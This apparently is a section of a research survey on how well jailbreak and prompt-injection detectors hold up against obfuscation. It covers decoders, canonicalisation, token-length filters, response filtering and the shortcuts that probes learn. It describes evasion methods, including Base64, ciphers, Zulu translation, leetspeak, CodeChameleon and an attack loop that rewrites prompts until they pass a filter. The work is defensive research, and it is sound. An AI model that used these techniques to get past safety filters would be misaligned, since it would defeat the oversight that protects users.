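When shown pictures of the text, the models kept 80.7% of their correct decisions after cross-script substitution, up from 76.2% with text input, and 78.1% after decomposition, down from 83.6%. The comparison is approximate because only ten of the twelve models accepted pictures. A picture preserves the resemblance between カロ and 加, which the character codes do not, so part of the cross-script loss probably came from failing to read the text. Warning the models that the text might be disguised raised the share of correct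 decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.4 points on text input, so inattention was probably not the main problem.

These models wrote out the intended message before giving a verdict, which may have helped them. A guardrail that outputs a single word doesn't do this. The study didn't test jailbreaks or encodings such as Base64, but a similar comparison works for those. If a detector flags a request in plain form but misses it in Base64, decoding the request first should restore most of the lost recall.

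### Adding decoders to a guardrail

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) places decoders in front of Llama Guard 3 8B. It first tries to decode the prompt as Base64. Ordinary words such as "tomatoes" can look like valid Base64, but they usually decode to unreadable bytes. If decoding fails, a language detector checks whether the prompt is in Zulu, which attackers have used to get around English-centred safety training, and a translation service translates any Zulu into English. For the remaining prompts, it tries each possible alphabet shift until the language detector recognises English. Llama Guard then classifies the result.

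Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts. They tested four versions on prompts made by applying ten attacks to 1,879 harmful requests. Three attacks used Base64, an alphabet-shift cipher and Zulu, and the other seven used templates or code. The paper doesn't state the false-positive rates, but readers can calculate them from its combined score, which is the square root of recall multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate.

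| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoders | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The decoders raised recall by 18.6 points without fine-tuning, but by only 1.7 points with it. Most of the 94.05% therefore comes from fine-tuning on the same ten attacks that appear in the test. The fine-tuning examples also seem to have been exclusively attacks, so the model could have learned to treat any encoded text as unsafe. This wouldn't show up in the test, because its 2,000 harmless prompts were ordinary, unencoded instructions. A decoder would probably help with encoded harmless prompts, since it gives the classifier the harmless text, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

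The results show that Llama Guard missed requests in the three encoded attacks mostly because it couldn't read them. It caught 81.6% of the requests in plain form, but only 2.6% in Base64, 4.8% in the cipher and 32.7% in Zulu. Restoring all three to 81.6% would raise average recall over the ten attacks by 20.5 points. The decoders raised it by 18.6 points, about nine-tenths of that.

With both decoders and fine-tuning, recall was 98.7% on Base64, 84.9% on the cipher and 76.3% on Zulu. Perfect decoding alone would have brought Base64 recall to only 81.6%, so fine-tuning must have contributed the rest. Zulu recall remained below the plain-text rate, perhaps because translation changed some of the requests.

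The decoders added about 38 milliseconds to a 333-millisecond check, and nearly all the added time went to trying alphabet shifts. The 38-millisecond figure is a median over all prompts, few of which were in Zulu, so it probably leaves out the time needed to contact a translation service.

A decoder can make the strength of obfuscation almost irrelevant, because a correctly decoded Base64 prompt is identical to the original, but it helps only with encodings the developer anticipated. When a decoder searches for a cipher, it also treats the prompt as a whole, so it works better on fully ciphered text than on mostly plain text. A guardrail with decoders could therefore perform better on heavy obfuscation than on mild obfuscation.

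### Reversing character changes

Canonicalisation converts altered characters back to a standard form before classification. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a Polish safety classifier from the company Billennium that uses this method. A program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, closes up spaced-out words, removes repeated characters and turns leetspeak back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone.

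The test altered 520 Polish prompts in six ways. F1 in the table is an average over five categories of harmful content and was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. The last two columns show how many of the classifier's decisions changed when the prompts were altered.

| Change | F1, as altered | F1, after reversal | Decisions changed, as altered | Decisions changed, after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
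| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |

Reversal recovered about 70% of the F1 lost to leetspeak, but only 54% of the F1 lost to the heavy combination. Changed decisions are a steadier measure than F1 because one of the five categories had only four test examples. Reversal also prevented more of these changes under leetspeak (about two-thirds) than under the combination (just over a third). The program doesn't try to restore accents, so the accent results stayed the same.

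Górski and colleagues warn that their test is a "partly closed loop", because the program reverses alterations they applied themselves. The classifier was also trained on look-alike letters, leetspeak and accent removal. The results show that the method works on alterations the team can generate, but not that it would stop an attacker who adapts to it. The test set also contains no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the reversal step causes false alarms.

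Cyrillic look-alike letters are easier to reverse than some other alterations because each usually has one obvious Latin counterpart. A program can therefore replace a hundred of them as well as it can replace one, which probably explains why mapping the letters back worked so well for Creanga and Dinu.

Leetspeak loses information. In a common version, both *i* and *l* become 1, so "tall" and "tail" both turn into "7411". A program can use nearby words to choose between them, but heavier leetspeak leaves fewer of those words intact. Decoding can also damage ordinary text, such as by turning "mp3" into "mpe". Typos are even harder to decode because no fixed rule reverses them.

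### Flagging the encoding itself

A system can also flag encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan's filter divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. They set the threshold at 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokeniser and between 2.69 and 2.81 for three others. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the speech from the earlier example averages 4.8 characters per token in plain form and 2.1 once ciphered.

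The gardening sentence from earlier shows how this measure changes with strength. Suppose a simplified tokeniser gives each digit its own token, and does the same for a space before a digit. It treats each unbroken run of letters, with any space before it, as one token. The sentence has 42 characters, including spaces.

| Version | Letters changed | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
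| Please water the tomato plants before noon | 0% | 7 | 6.0 |
| Please wat3r the tomato plants bef0re noon | 6% | 11 | 3.8 |
| Pl3ase w4ter th3 t0mato pl4nts bef0re n0on | 19% | 20 | 2.1 |
| P13453 w473r 7h3 70m470 p14n75 b3f0r3 n00n | 67% | 38 | 1.1 |

With a threshold of 2.92, the filter would miss the mildest leetspeak and flag the two heavier versions. A real tokeniser would split some of these words differently, but changing more letters would still tend to shorten the tokens.

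Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded copies of each, in Base64, binary, reversed text, leetspeak and an alphabet-shift cipher. The filter separated plain prompts from each type of encoding with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the tokeniser and the encoding. For each tokeniser, accuracy was identical for every encoding except reversed text, which suggests that nearly all the errors were false alarms on the plain prompts used in every comparison. If so, the filter flagged about 0.4% to 1.2% of plain prompts.

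They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, but this probably made little difference because there were so many prompts and only one threshold per tokeniser. The larger limitation is that they tested only heavy leetspeak, with every *a*, *b*, *e*, *g*, *i*, *l*, *o*, *s* and *t* replaced.

Combining this filter with an ordinary detector could make medium obfuscation the hardest to catch. The next table reuses the invented results for the detector trained on plain prompts, taken from the train-by-test table, and adds invented results for an obfuscation filter. The two systems' mistakes are assumed to be independent.

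| System | Plain | Mild (10%) | Medium (30%) | Heavy (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches | 95% | 75% | 45% | 20% |
| Obfuscation filter flags | 1% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| At least one flags | 95% | 76% | 67% | 99% |

Recall falls to 67% at the medium level, then rises to 99% at the heavy level. An operator who tested only plain and fully encoded prompts would measure recall of at least 95% on both and miss the drop at the medium level. The 99% recall is also not evidence that the filter recognises harm, since it would flag nearly all harmless prompts altered the same way.

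A long plain passage can hide a short encoded one by raising the average for the whole prompt. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest checking every run of five tokens separately. They give an example but report no false-positive rate. A 500-token prompt contains 496 such runs, and an ordinary number or abbreviation in any of them could set off the filter, so the threshold for whole prompts may be too strict for runs this short.

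### Harmless text with short tokens

Very short prompts can fall below the threshold without any obfuscation. Zychlinski and Kainan report that their method can detect encoded prompts as short as about three tokens. But an ordinary prompt like "Hi" has only two characters, so it can't average more than 2.0 characters per token. The filter would flag it under all four tokenisers unless the operator set a minimum length.

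Computer code has a similar problem because of its many symbols and single letters. The fragment "for(i=0;i<9;i++)" has 16 characters, so GPT-4o's tokeniser would have to fit it into five tokens to keep it above the threshold. Code with long variable names and comments would score higher, and tokenisers do learn common code patterns. The study included no dedicated collection of source code, so its low false-positive rate may not hold for a coding assistant. Programmers also paste in Base64 strings for legitimate reasons, and the filter would wrongly treat these as attacks after correctly detecting that they are encoded.

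Other languages cause more false alarms. Zychlinski and Kainan found that their measure became much worse at separating encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic, which also produce few characters per token. They address this with the older GPT-2 tokeniser, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. Each token decodes to at least one character, often a placeholder. The three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?") become six tokens, so the decoded pieces add up to at least twice the length of the original. For English, the two lengths are equal. The filter can therefore detect text in such scripts and treat it separately, but it doesn't check whether that text is obfuscated.

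This doesn't help with less common languages that use the Latin alphabet. The Zulu word for "thank you", "ngiyabonga", has ten letters, so GPT-4o's threshold would flag it if the tokeniser split it into four or more pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test such languages. DecipherGuard translates Zulu, which is fairer to Zulu speakers because the detector can then classify what they wrote.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does with a flagged prompt. If it refuses the prompt, the user gets no answer, but sending the prompt to a decoder or a larger guardrail only makes the user wait a little longer, so the operator can tolerate more false alarms. Wang and colleagues also advise against treating unusual writing as a sign of harm in itself, since dialects, mixed scripts and creative typography all look irregular.

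### Checking the response as well as the prompt

If the target model answers an encoded request in plain language, a filter can judge the answer without decoding the request. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on both prompts and responses, using 417 harmful requests and several kinds of attack. One attack, CodeChameleon, presents an encrypted request as a programming task and includes the function that decrypts it. The table shows how often two filters flagged the prompts and the responses.

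| Target model | Harmful responses | OpenAI filter: prompts | OpenAI filter: responses | Llama Guard: prompts | Llama Guard: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 10% | 59% | 39% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 1% | 53% | 39% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 3% | 36% | 43% | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B | 19% | 3% | 19% | 54% | 34% |

All percentages are shares of the harmful requests. OpenAI's filter flagged almost none of the prompts, but the share of responses it flagged was close to the share that a separate judge model labeled harmful. Llama Guard flagged more responses than the judge did, either because it applied a stricter standard or because it raised more false alarms.

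A filter that flags few responses isn't necessarily failing, because a refusal contains nothing to flag. The study's "pass rate" counts any request where the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the response, even if the target model refused, so it is often higher than the attack's success rate without a filter.

Some filters caught CodeChameleon at the prompt stage. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 flagged at least 97% of the prompts for every target model. It may have decoded the hidden request or only reacted to the format, and the study can't distinguish these because it didn't include harmless requests in the same format. InjecGuard, a small injection detector, flagged every CodeChameleon prompt for six target models and none for Llama-2, which suggests that it was reacting to the format. PromptGuard also flagged nearly every attack, but its false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts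 was 100%, compared with 5% for OpenAI's filter, 6% for Llama Guard and 14% for o3.

Checking responses also has drawbacks. The target model has to answer before the filter can act, and a service that displays text as the model writes it might show part of a harmful answer first. If the response were encoded, the filter would have the same trouble reading it as it would an encoded prompt, so the system would need to decode both prompts and responses.

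### Evading filters and producing harm

Obfuscation heavy enough to evade a filter may also stop the attack from working, as happened with leetspeak and encodings in the earlier experiment on five open-weight models. Xin and colleagues similarly conclude from comparing different attacks that some of the more advanced ones evade detection but succeed less often.

Their results for Mistral-7B fit this description. An attack called Adaptive got harmful responses to 99% of requests, but OpenAI's filter flagged all its prompts. The filter flagged only 3% of CodeChameleon's prompts, but that attack's success rate was 42%. On GPT-4o, the pattern was the reverse. The two most successful attacks were ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it in an invented scenario, and CodeChameleon, with success rates of 76% and 71%. OpenAI's filter also flagged their prompts least often, at 29% and 10%. If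 the target model can follow complicated instructions, an attacker may be able to both evade the filter and get harmful responses, so an operator shouldn't assume that prompts which evade the filter will fail.

These attacks differ in much more than how heavily they disguise a request, so comparing them can't show how effectiveness changes as one kind of obfuscation gets heavier. A separate experiment used a single attack method, TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another model produces a harmful response. TAP's success rate on Mistral-7B was 97.6% without a filter and 28.4% with OpenAI's filter. When Xin and colleagues changed TAP to keep rewriting until the response also passed the filter, its success rate rose to 88.3%, but it needed 68% more rewriting rounds on average.

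Evading the filter therefore took this attacker some extra computation and lowered its success rate by about 9 points. TAP rewords requests in ordinary language, so evasion could be much harder for an attacker who relies on encodings that the target model struggles to read. But the experiment shows that checking responses is less reliable when an attacker can test rewritten prompts on the same filter.

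## What detectors learn in place of harmful intent

Several of the detectors described so far reacted to properties such as odd spelling, an official-sounding prefix or the JSON around a question, rather than to harm. These properties are shortcut features, which separate attacks from benign prompts in the training data without reflecting harmful intent. Heavier obfuscation could remove a shortcut from attacks, so that a detector relying on it misses them, or add the shortcut to harmless prompts and cause false alarms.

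### Probes that miss plainly harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last-token, last-layer activations of seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The training data combined harmless instructions from Alpaca with harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven models.

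| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Same collections as in training | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The paper summarises the loss as 15 to 99 percentage points, but its detailed results show losses of 4 to 21 points on the harmless prompts and 56 to 99 points on the harmful ones.

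These figures depend on the default threshold, but lowering it wouldn't fix the worst probes. The Llama-3.1-70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged 5.4% of the harmless Dolly prompts but only 0.4% of the harmful AdvBench prompts.

One possible reason is that the probe learned to treat questions as attacks, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca contains many commands. Such a probe would tend to miss AdvBench requests, which are mostly commands, and flag the many ordinary questions in Dolly. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

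Shallow information was also enough to do well on the ordinary test. Naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short word sequences, were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar collections. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, reached 94% to 98%. The last-layer probes' high scores are therefore weak evidence that they recognised harm, although they may not have used the same shallow information.

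### Sentence patterns and trigger words

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure too. The results below are for AdvBench and HarmBench, with probes on three models.

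| Version | Harmful? | Original sentence pattern? | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 99–100% |
| Harmful words replaced | No | Yes | 64–79% |
| Replaced, then paraphrased | No | No | 0–17% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless sentences until paraphrasing changed their form. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on "instructional patterns", meaning the typical structure and phrasing of harmful requests. The experiment suggests that wording and structure matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of grammar. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, so fragments of the harmful words may have survived. Paraphrasing could also have changed the sentences' vocabulary and length.

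The design also lacks a fourth condition, harmful requests in a different sentence pattern. If the probes missed those, the case that they learned sentence structure instead of harmful intent would be much stronger. Their poor results on new collections of harmful prompts suggest this, but those prompts also differ in subject and source.

Individual words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as one about how to kill a Python process. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, counts how often 26 suspicious terms occur in its data. At least one appears in 71.0% of successful attacks, 23.9% of ordinary benign runs, and 97.3% of harmless runs designed to resemble attacks. A detector based on these terms would flag successful attacks more often than ordinary runs, but it would flag the harmless lookalikes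 most often.

A word can help predict that a prompt is a jailbreak without being connected to harm. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* lists "chatgpt", "ai" and "openai" as the most common keywords in its jailbreak prompts. Benign prompts also mention ChatGPT, but jailbreaks are more likely to name OpenAI, perhaps because they discuss the company's rules. A detector that learned this association might not benefit from it when attackers target another company's model.

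When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models to classify prompts directly, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100% on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models therefore had information about harm that the probes failed to use. The paper doesn't report the same test on the reworded prompts or XSTest, so we don't know whether direct questioning avoids those false alarms.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

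Fomin examined a broader shortcut, the dataset a prompt came from. His 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, including harmless emails, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract passwords. Six contain only attacks and five only benign prompts. A probe can classify every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset.

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't expose this, because it puts prompts from the same datasets in both training and test data. Fomin therefore held out each dataset in turn (leave-one-dataset-out testing), as David and colleagues did in their typo experiment. He merged a small password dataset into a similar larger one, which left 17 rounds.

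A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, a difference of 8.4 points. The difference was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. The next table shows the Llama probe's accuracy on the six datasets that have an official test set.

| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
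|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use somewhat different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Enron contains only harmless emails, so its 16.6-point gap is a rise in false alarms, from 0.8% to 17.4%. Mosscap contains only attacks, and the probe missed 20.6% of them instead of 0.5%. The gap averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with both classes, so single-class datasets aren't the only cause.

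Part of the loss in AUROC may come from differences in scoring between probes. Fomin pooled the results from 17 separately trained probes, and pooled AUROC falls if one probe gives higher scores overall than another, even when each ranks its own test prompts well. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, which suggests that the probes' overall score levels did differ.

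Adding more datasets to the training data helps, especially if one resembles the test set. Fomin's Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench when trained on the other datasets, while Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model, each trained with one harmful collection, caught 15.2% or 41.7%. But Fomin's training data included HarmBench, which also contains direct harmful requests. When he held out both AdvBench and HarmBench, average recall on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

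Using the same requests doesn't guarantee transfer to new attack methods either. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 requests and trained probes to predict whether each attack would succeed. On methods left out of training, the probes' average accuracy was mostly below 70% on balanced data, where guessing gives 50%. Predicting whether an attack will succeed is a different task from detecting it, but changing the attack method was enough to lower accuracy with the same dataset.

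### The estimate that 28% of top features are shortcuts

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to look for features tied to particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. Researchers can often interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The autoencoder for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token.

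Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features, then retrained it once without each dataset. For feature *j*, the retention score is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the feature's weight with all the datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset *i*. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without the emails and 0.3 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.15, because removing Mosscap eliminates 85% of its weight.

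Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention of 0.5 or less. Eight of these barely separated attacks from benign prompts overall. The other six were much more active on attacks, so simply comparing the two classes would have made them look useful. The share of low-retention features depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. On Gemma, it was 44% at the standard cut-off.

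A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for six of the features and supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks, so even a feature that correctly recognised these attacks would lose much of its weight when Mosscap was missing. But every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system prompt and secret password, so a probe could also identify the whole dataset without learning anything about extraction.

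Removing the 14 features from the classifier lowered its mean AUROC on held-out datasets only slightly, from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that these features cause the drop in performance. Other features probably carry the same information, since a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the autoencoder's features with 96.6% accuracy.

The information that identifies a dataset also overlaps with the evidence of an attack. When Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified datasets, accuracy fell by 1.75 points, and recall rose by 21.4 points on one injection dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing random directions barely changed accuracy. None of the seven remedies he tried raised overall accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

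*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a different type of classifier, which compares prompts with stored prototypes. In its tests across datasets, the mean false positive rate fell from 47.3% to 32.6%, but the miss rate rose from 16.7% to 26.1%. AUROC over all twelve transfers improved by only 0.0055, so moving the threshold might have produced much of the same change.

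Large collections can contain the same shortcut. JailbreakDB, released with *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025), has 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 benign prompts from 14. It records the source of each prompt, so developers can at least hold out whole sources.

### Conversation position and text length

Some shortcuts still work when the test uses new data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that monitor AI agents in AgentDojo, a simulator of banking, office, messaging and travel applications. The probes have to recognise the moment when an agent has just read an injected instruction. In the usual evaluation, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations.

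Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that received only seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing the lengths of the prompt and the tool outputs. It used neither the text nor the model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. With the position numbers alone, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.86. AgentDojo inserts attacks at predictable moments and usually makes the tool output longer, so position and length are strong clues to whether an attack is present.

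A "clean twin", which is the same moment in the same task without the injection, removes most of this advantage because the position no longer differs. The classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 against these twins. Kale and Vishwanath also built look-alikes, which are close to the attack in length and contain a harmless notice in the same formatting. Against these, AUROC fell further, to between 0.59 and 0.65.

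*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe tested on an agent that reads screenshots. The probe separated visual injections from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998, but it separated them from a scrambled control with no readable instruction with an AUROC of only 0.489, which is about chance. The control scored slightly higher on average than the real injections, at 0.997 compared with 0.966. The test used just 20 real injections, but the probe was clearly responding to something that didn't depend on a readable instruction.

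### Training with matched harmless examples

Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data, along with other moments from clean conversations and attacks without special formatting. They kept the same type of classifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of the data. The figures are medians over six open models at the default threshold.

| Test case | Familiar applications, before → after | New applications, before → after |
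|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% → 17% | 39% → 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes flagged | 95% → 11% | 81% → 10% |
| Harmless instructions to people flagged | 81% → 33% | 58% → 15% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 97% → 96% | 89% → 58% |

In familiar applications, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. False alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. Recall on plain-text attacks in new applications also dropped, which is a serious drawback, although part of the drop comes from lower scores overall.

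Each kind of harmless example mainly corrected the shortcut it targeted. In a separate comparison, adding only twins to the training data cut the false alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%, but the rate on look-alikes was still 89%. Adding only look-alikes cut the rate on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the detector still flagged 37% of twins. Adding an equal number of clean moments from other positions lowered the rate on twins only to 45%, so the matching mattered more than the amount of harmless data.

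The benefit carried over only partly to new formatting. All the look-alikes in training used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath tested harmless notices in two other templates, matching cut false alarms in familiar applications from 92% to 49%. The rate with the training template was 11%. Matching also cut a simple word-count classifier's false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%.

The difference is much smaller at a stricter threshold. At a threshold that flagged 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs, the classifier caught 82% of successful attacks before the extra training and 74% after it. Matched examples are therefore most useful when harmless traffic often resembles an attack or when the operator can't set the threshold on local data.

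### Asking the model to classify the prompt

The models in the study by Wang and colleagues could classify harmful prompts when asked, which suggests another remedy, adding a suffix that asks the model to classify the prompt. David and Fomin tested such suffixes on held-out datasets. Their comparison of several suffixes of similar length shows which part of the instruction helps. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with no added text.

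| Added instruction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped Llama and Gemma even when the labels had no meaning, so the improvement doesn't depend on words like "malicious" in the instruction. Qwen's AUROC was already high without the instruction, which left less room to improve.

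Meaningful labels mattered more at a strict threshold. On Llama, the A-or-B instruction raised AUROC by 3.6 points but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 8.4 points, whereas the malicious-or-benign instruction raised that recall substantially. The effect also varied between datasets. On Llama, AUROC rose from 80.9% to 91.1% for HarmBench but fell from 95.4% to 93.5% for Jayavibhav.

The added text may help by making attacks from different datasets look more alike to the probe. For each source, David and Fomin calculated the direction from the average benign activation to the average malicious one. On Gemma, adding a classification instruction as a suffix raised the average cosine similarity between these directions from 0.18 (nearly unrelated) to 0.90 (closely aligned). Llama and Qwen represented attacks from different sources fairly consistently even without a suffix.

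David and Fomin cite the earlier experiment by David and colleagues as evidence of robustness to typos, but that experiment used a neutral suffix. A classification instruction may help with obfuscated prompts if the model works out the meaning as it reads, but it has no obvious advantage when the model can't read the prompt.

### What heavier obfuscation would do to each shortcut

None of these studies varied obfuscation strength, so the effects in the next table are inferences from how the alterations work.

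| Shortcut | Leetspeak in keywords only | Leetspeak throughout | Full Base64 encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words | Mostly disguised | Disguised | Hidden |
| Sentence pattern and format | Mostly intact | Word order and punctuation remain | Hidden, but a request to decode may replace it |
| Length in tokens | Slightly longer | Much longer | Much longer |
| Source style | Mostly intact | Largely disguised | Hidden, but all encoded prompts look alike |

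Trigger words would be the first cue that detectors lose, because even light obfuscation often targets them. A word-count classifier would then lose little more as the obfuscation gets heavier, while a detector that can read misspelt words might lose the cue more gradually. In either case, recall would probably fall, but so would false alarms on harmless questions that contain the same words.

Leetspeak is more likely to preserve a prompt's format than its wording, because it leaves line breaks, brackets and punctuation in place. A detector that recognises a jailbreak template by its layout could keep catching it after the harmful words become unreadable, but it would also keep flagging harmless prompts with that layout. With Base64, the only text the detector can process might be the instruction to decode, which is the same for harmful and harmless requests.

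Splitting words into many tokens makes a prompt longer. A probe that relied on length would therefore score every prompt obfuscated this way as more like an attack if attacks in its training data were usually longer than benign prompts, and less like one if they were usually shorter. Obfuscation wouldn't change a prompt's position in the conversation, so a probe that relied on position could appear perfectly robust to it.

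Heavy obfuscation would hide much of the vocabulary and style that identify a prompt's source. However, prompts altered by the same obfuscation script could share a new style. If only the attacks in the training data were altered, the detector could learn to recognise the script.

In one of Fomin's examples, a role-play jailbreak in plain English, two of the ten features that contributed most to the probe's score were labeled "Non-English/encoding" and "Garbled characters", and both had positive weights. If the labels are accurate, obfuscation might activate these features more strongly and raise the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts. The labels are doubtful, though, because the prompt contained neither encoding nor garbled text.

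These effects can push a detector's score in opposite directions. Mild obfuscation might lower an attack's score by disguising its trigger words, and heavy obfuscation might raise it again by making the text longer and stranger. Recall could then rise again at high strengths even though the detector still isn't detecting harmful intent. Only tests on obfuscated benign prompts would reveal this, because the detector would flag those too.

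### An experiment that changes one property at a time

Heavy leetspeak changes both the spelling of a prompt and its length in tokens. In the simplified tokeniser used earlier, the gardening sentence grew from 7 tokens to 38. An experimenter can change only the length by adding 31 tokens of plain text about gardening. They can change only the spelling by starting with a longer prompt, applying leetspeak and removing enough of the neutral text to restore the original token count.

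Combining the two changes gives four versions of every harmful and benign prompt. In this invented example, scores in each class have a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate on short plain prompts.

| Version | Mean score, attacks | Mean score, benign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, short | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Plain, long | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Leetspeak, short | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
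| Leetspeak, long | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Extra length raises both scores by 1 and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so an operator could correct for it by moving the threshold. Leetspeak reduces the difference from 4.0 to 1.5, which moving the threshold cannot correct. Between the first and last rows, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 37%, but recall falls only from 95% to 88% because the extra length offsets much of the drop in attack scores. An experimenter who compared only those two rows, and only for attacks, might therefore conclude that the detector still works well.

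Biswas found that a coherent document hid an injection from a detector much better than filler of the same length. The experiment therefore needs both kinds of neutral text, to separate the effect of length from the effect of content. It also needs versions with the text before the request and after it, since the position would matter for probes that read only the last token.

The same approach works for the other shortcuts:

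- **Trigger words:** replace "kill a process" with "stop a process" in a harmless question, and reword harmful requests to avoid obvious terms without changing what they ask for.
- **Sentence pattern:** write every request as both a question and a command.
- **Format:** put every request in the same layout, with and without obfuscation.
- **Source style:** have the same people write both the harmful and the benign prompts, then repeat the test with a second group of writers.

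Researchers have already built parts of this design. Tehabsim and colleagues started with SAA attack data that mostly repeats one request with different suffixes, so a detector could learn that request instead of the attack. They combined the template and suffixes with 850 different requests and also tested those requests without the suffixes. David and Fomin used instructions of matched length to separate the effect of asking for a classification from the effect of adding text.

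Testing a trained detector shows which properties change its scores, but finding out whether the training data caused that sensitivity requires training new detectors. An experimenter could train one on mildly obfuscated attacks and shorter, unobfuscated benign prompts, and a second on the same attacks with the benign prompts obfuscated and matched for length. The experimenter would then test both on the same heavily obfuscated test set. If the second detector separated attacks from benign prompts better, the mismatch in the first detector's training data would explain part of its failure.

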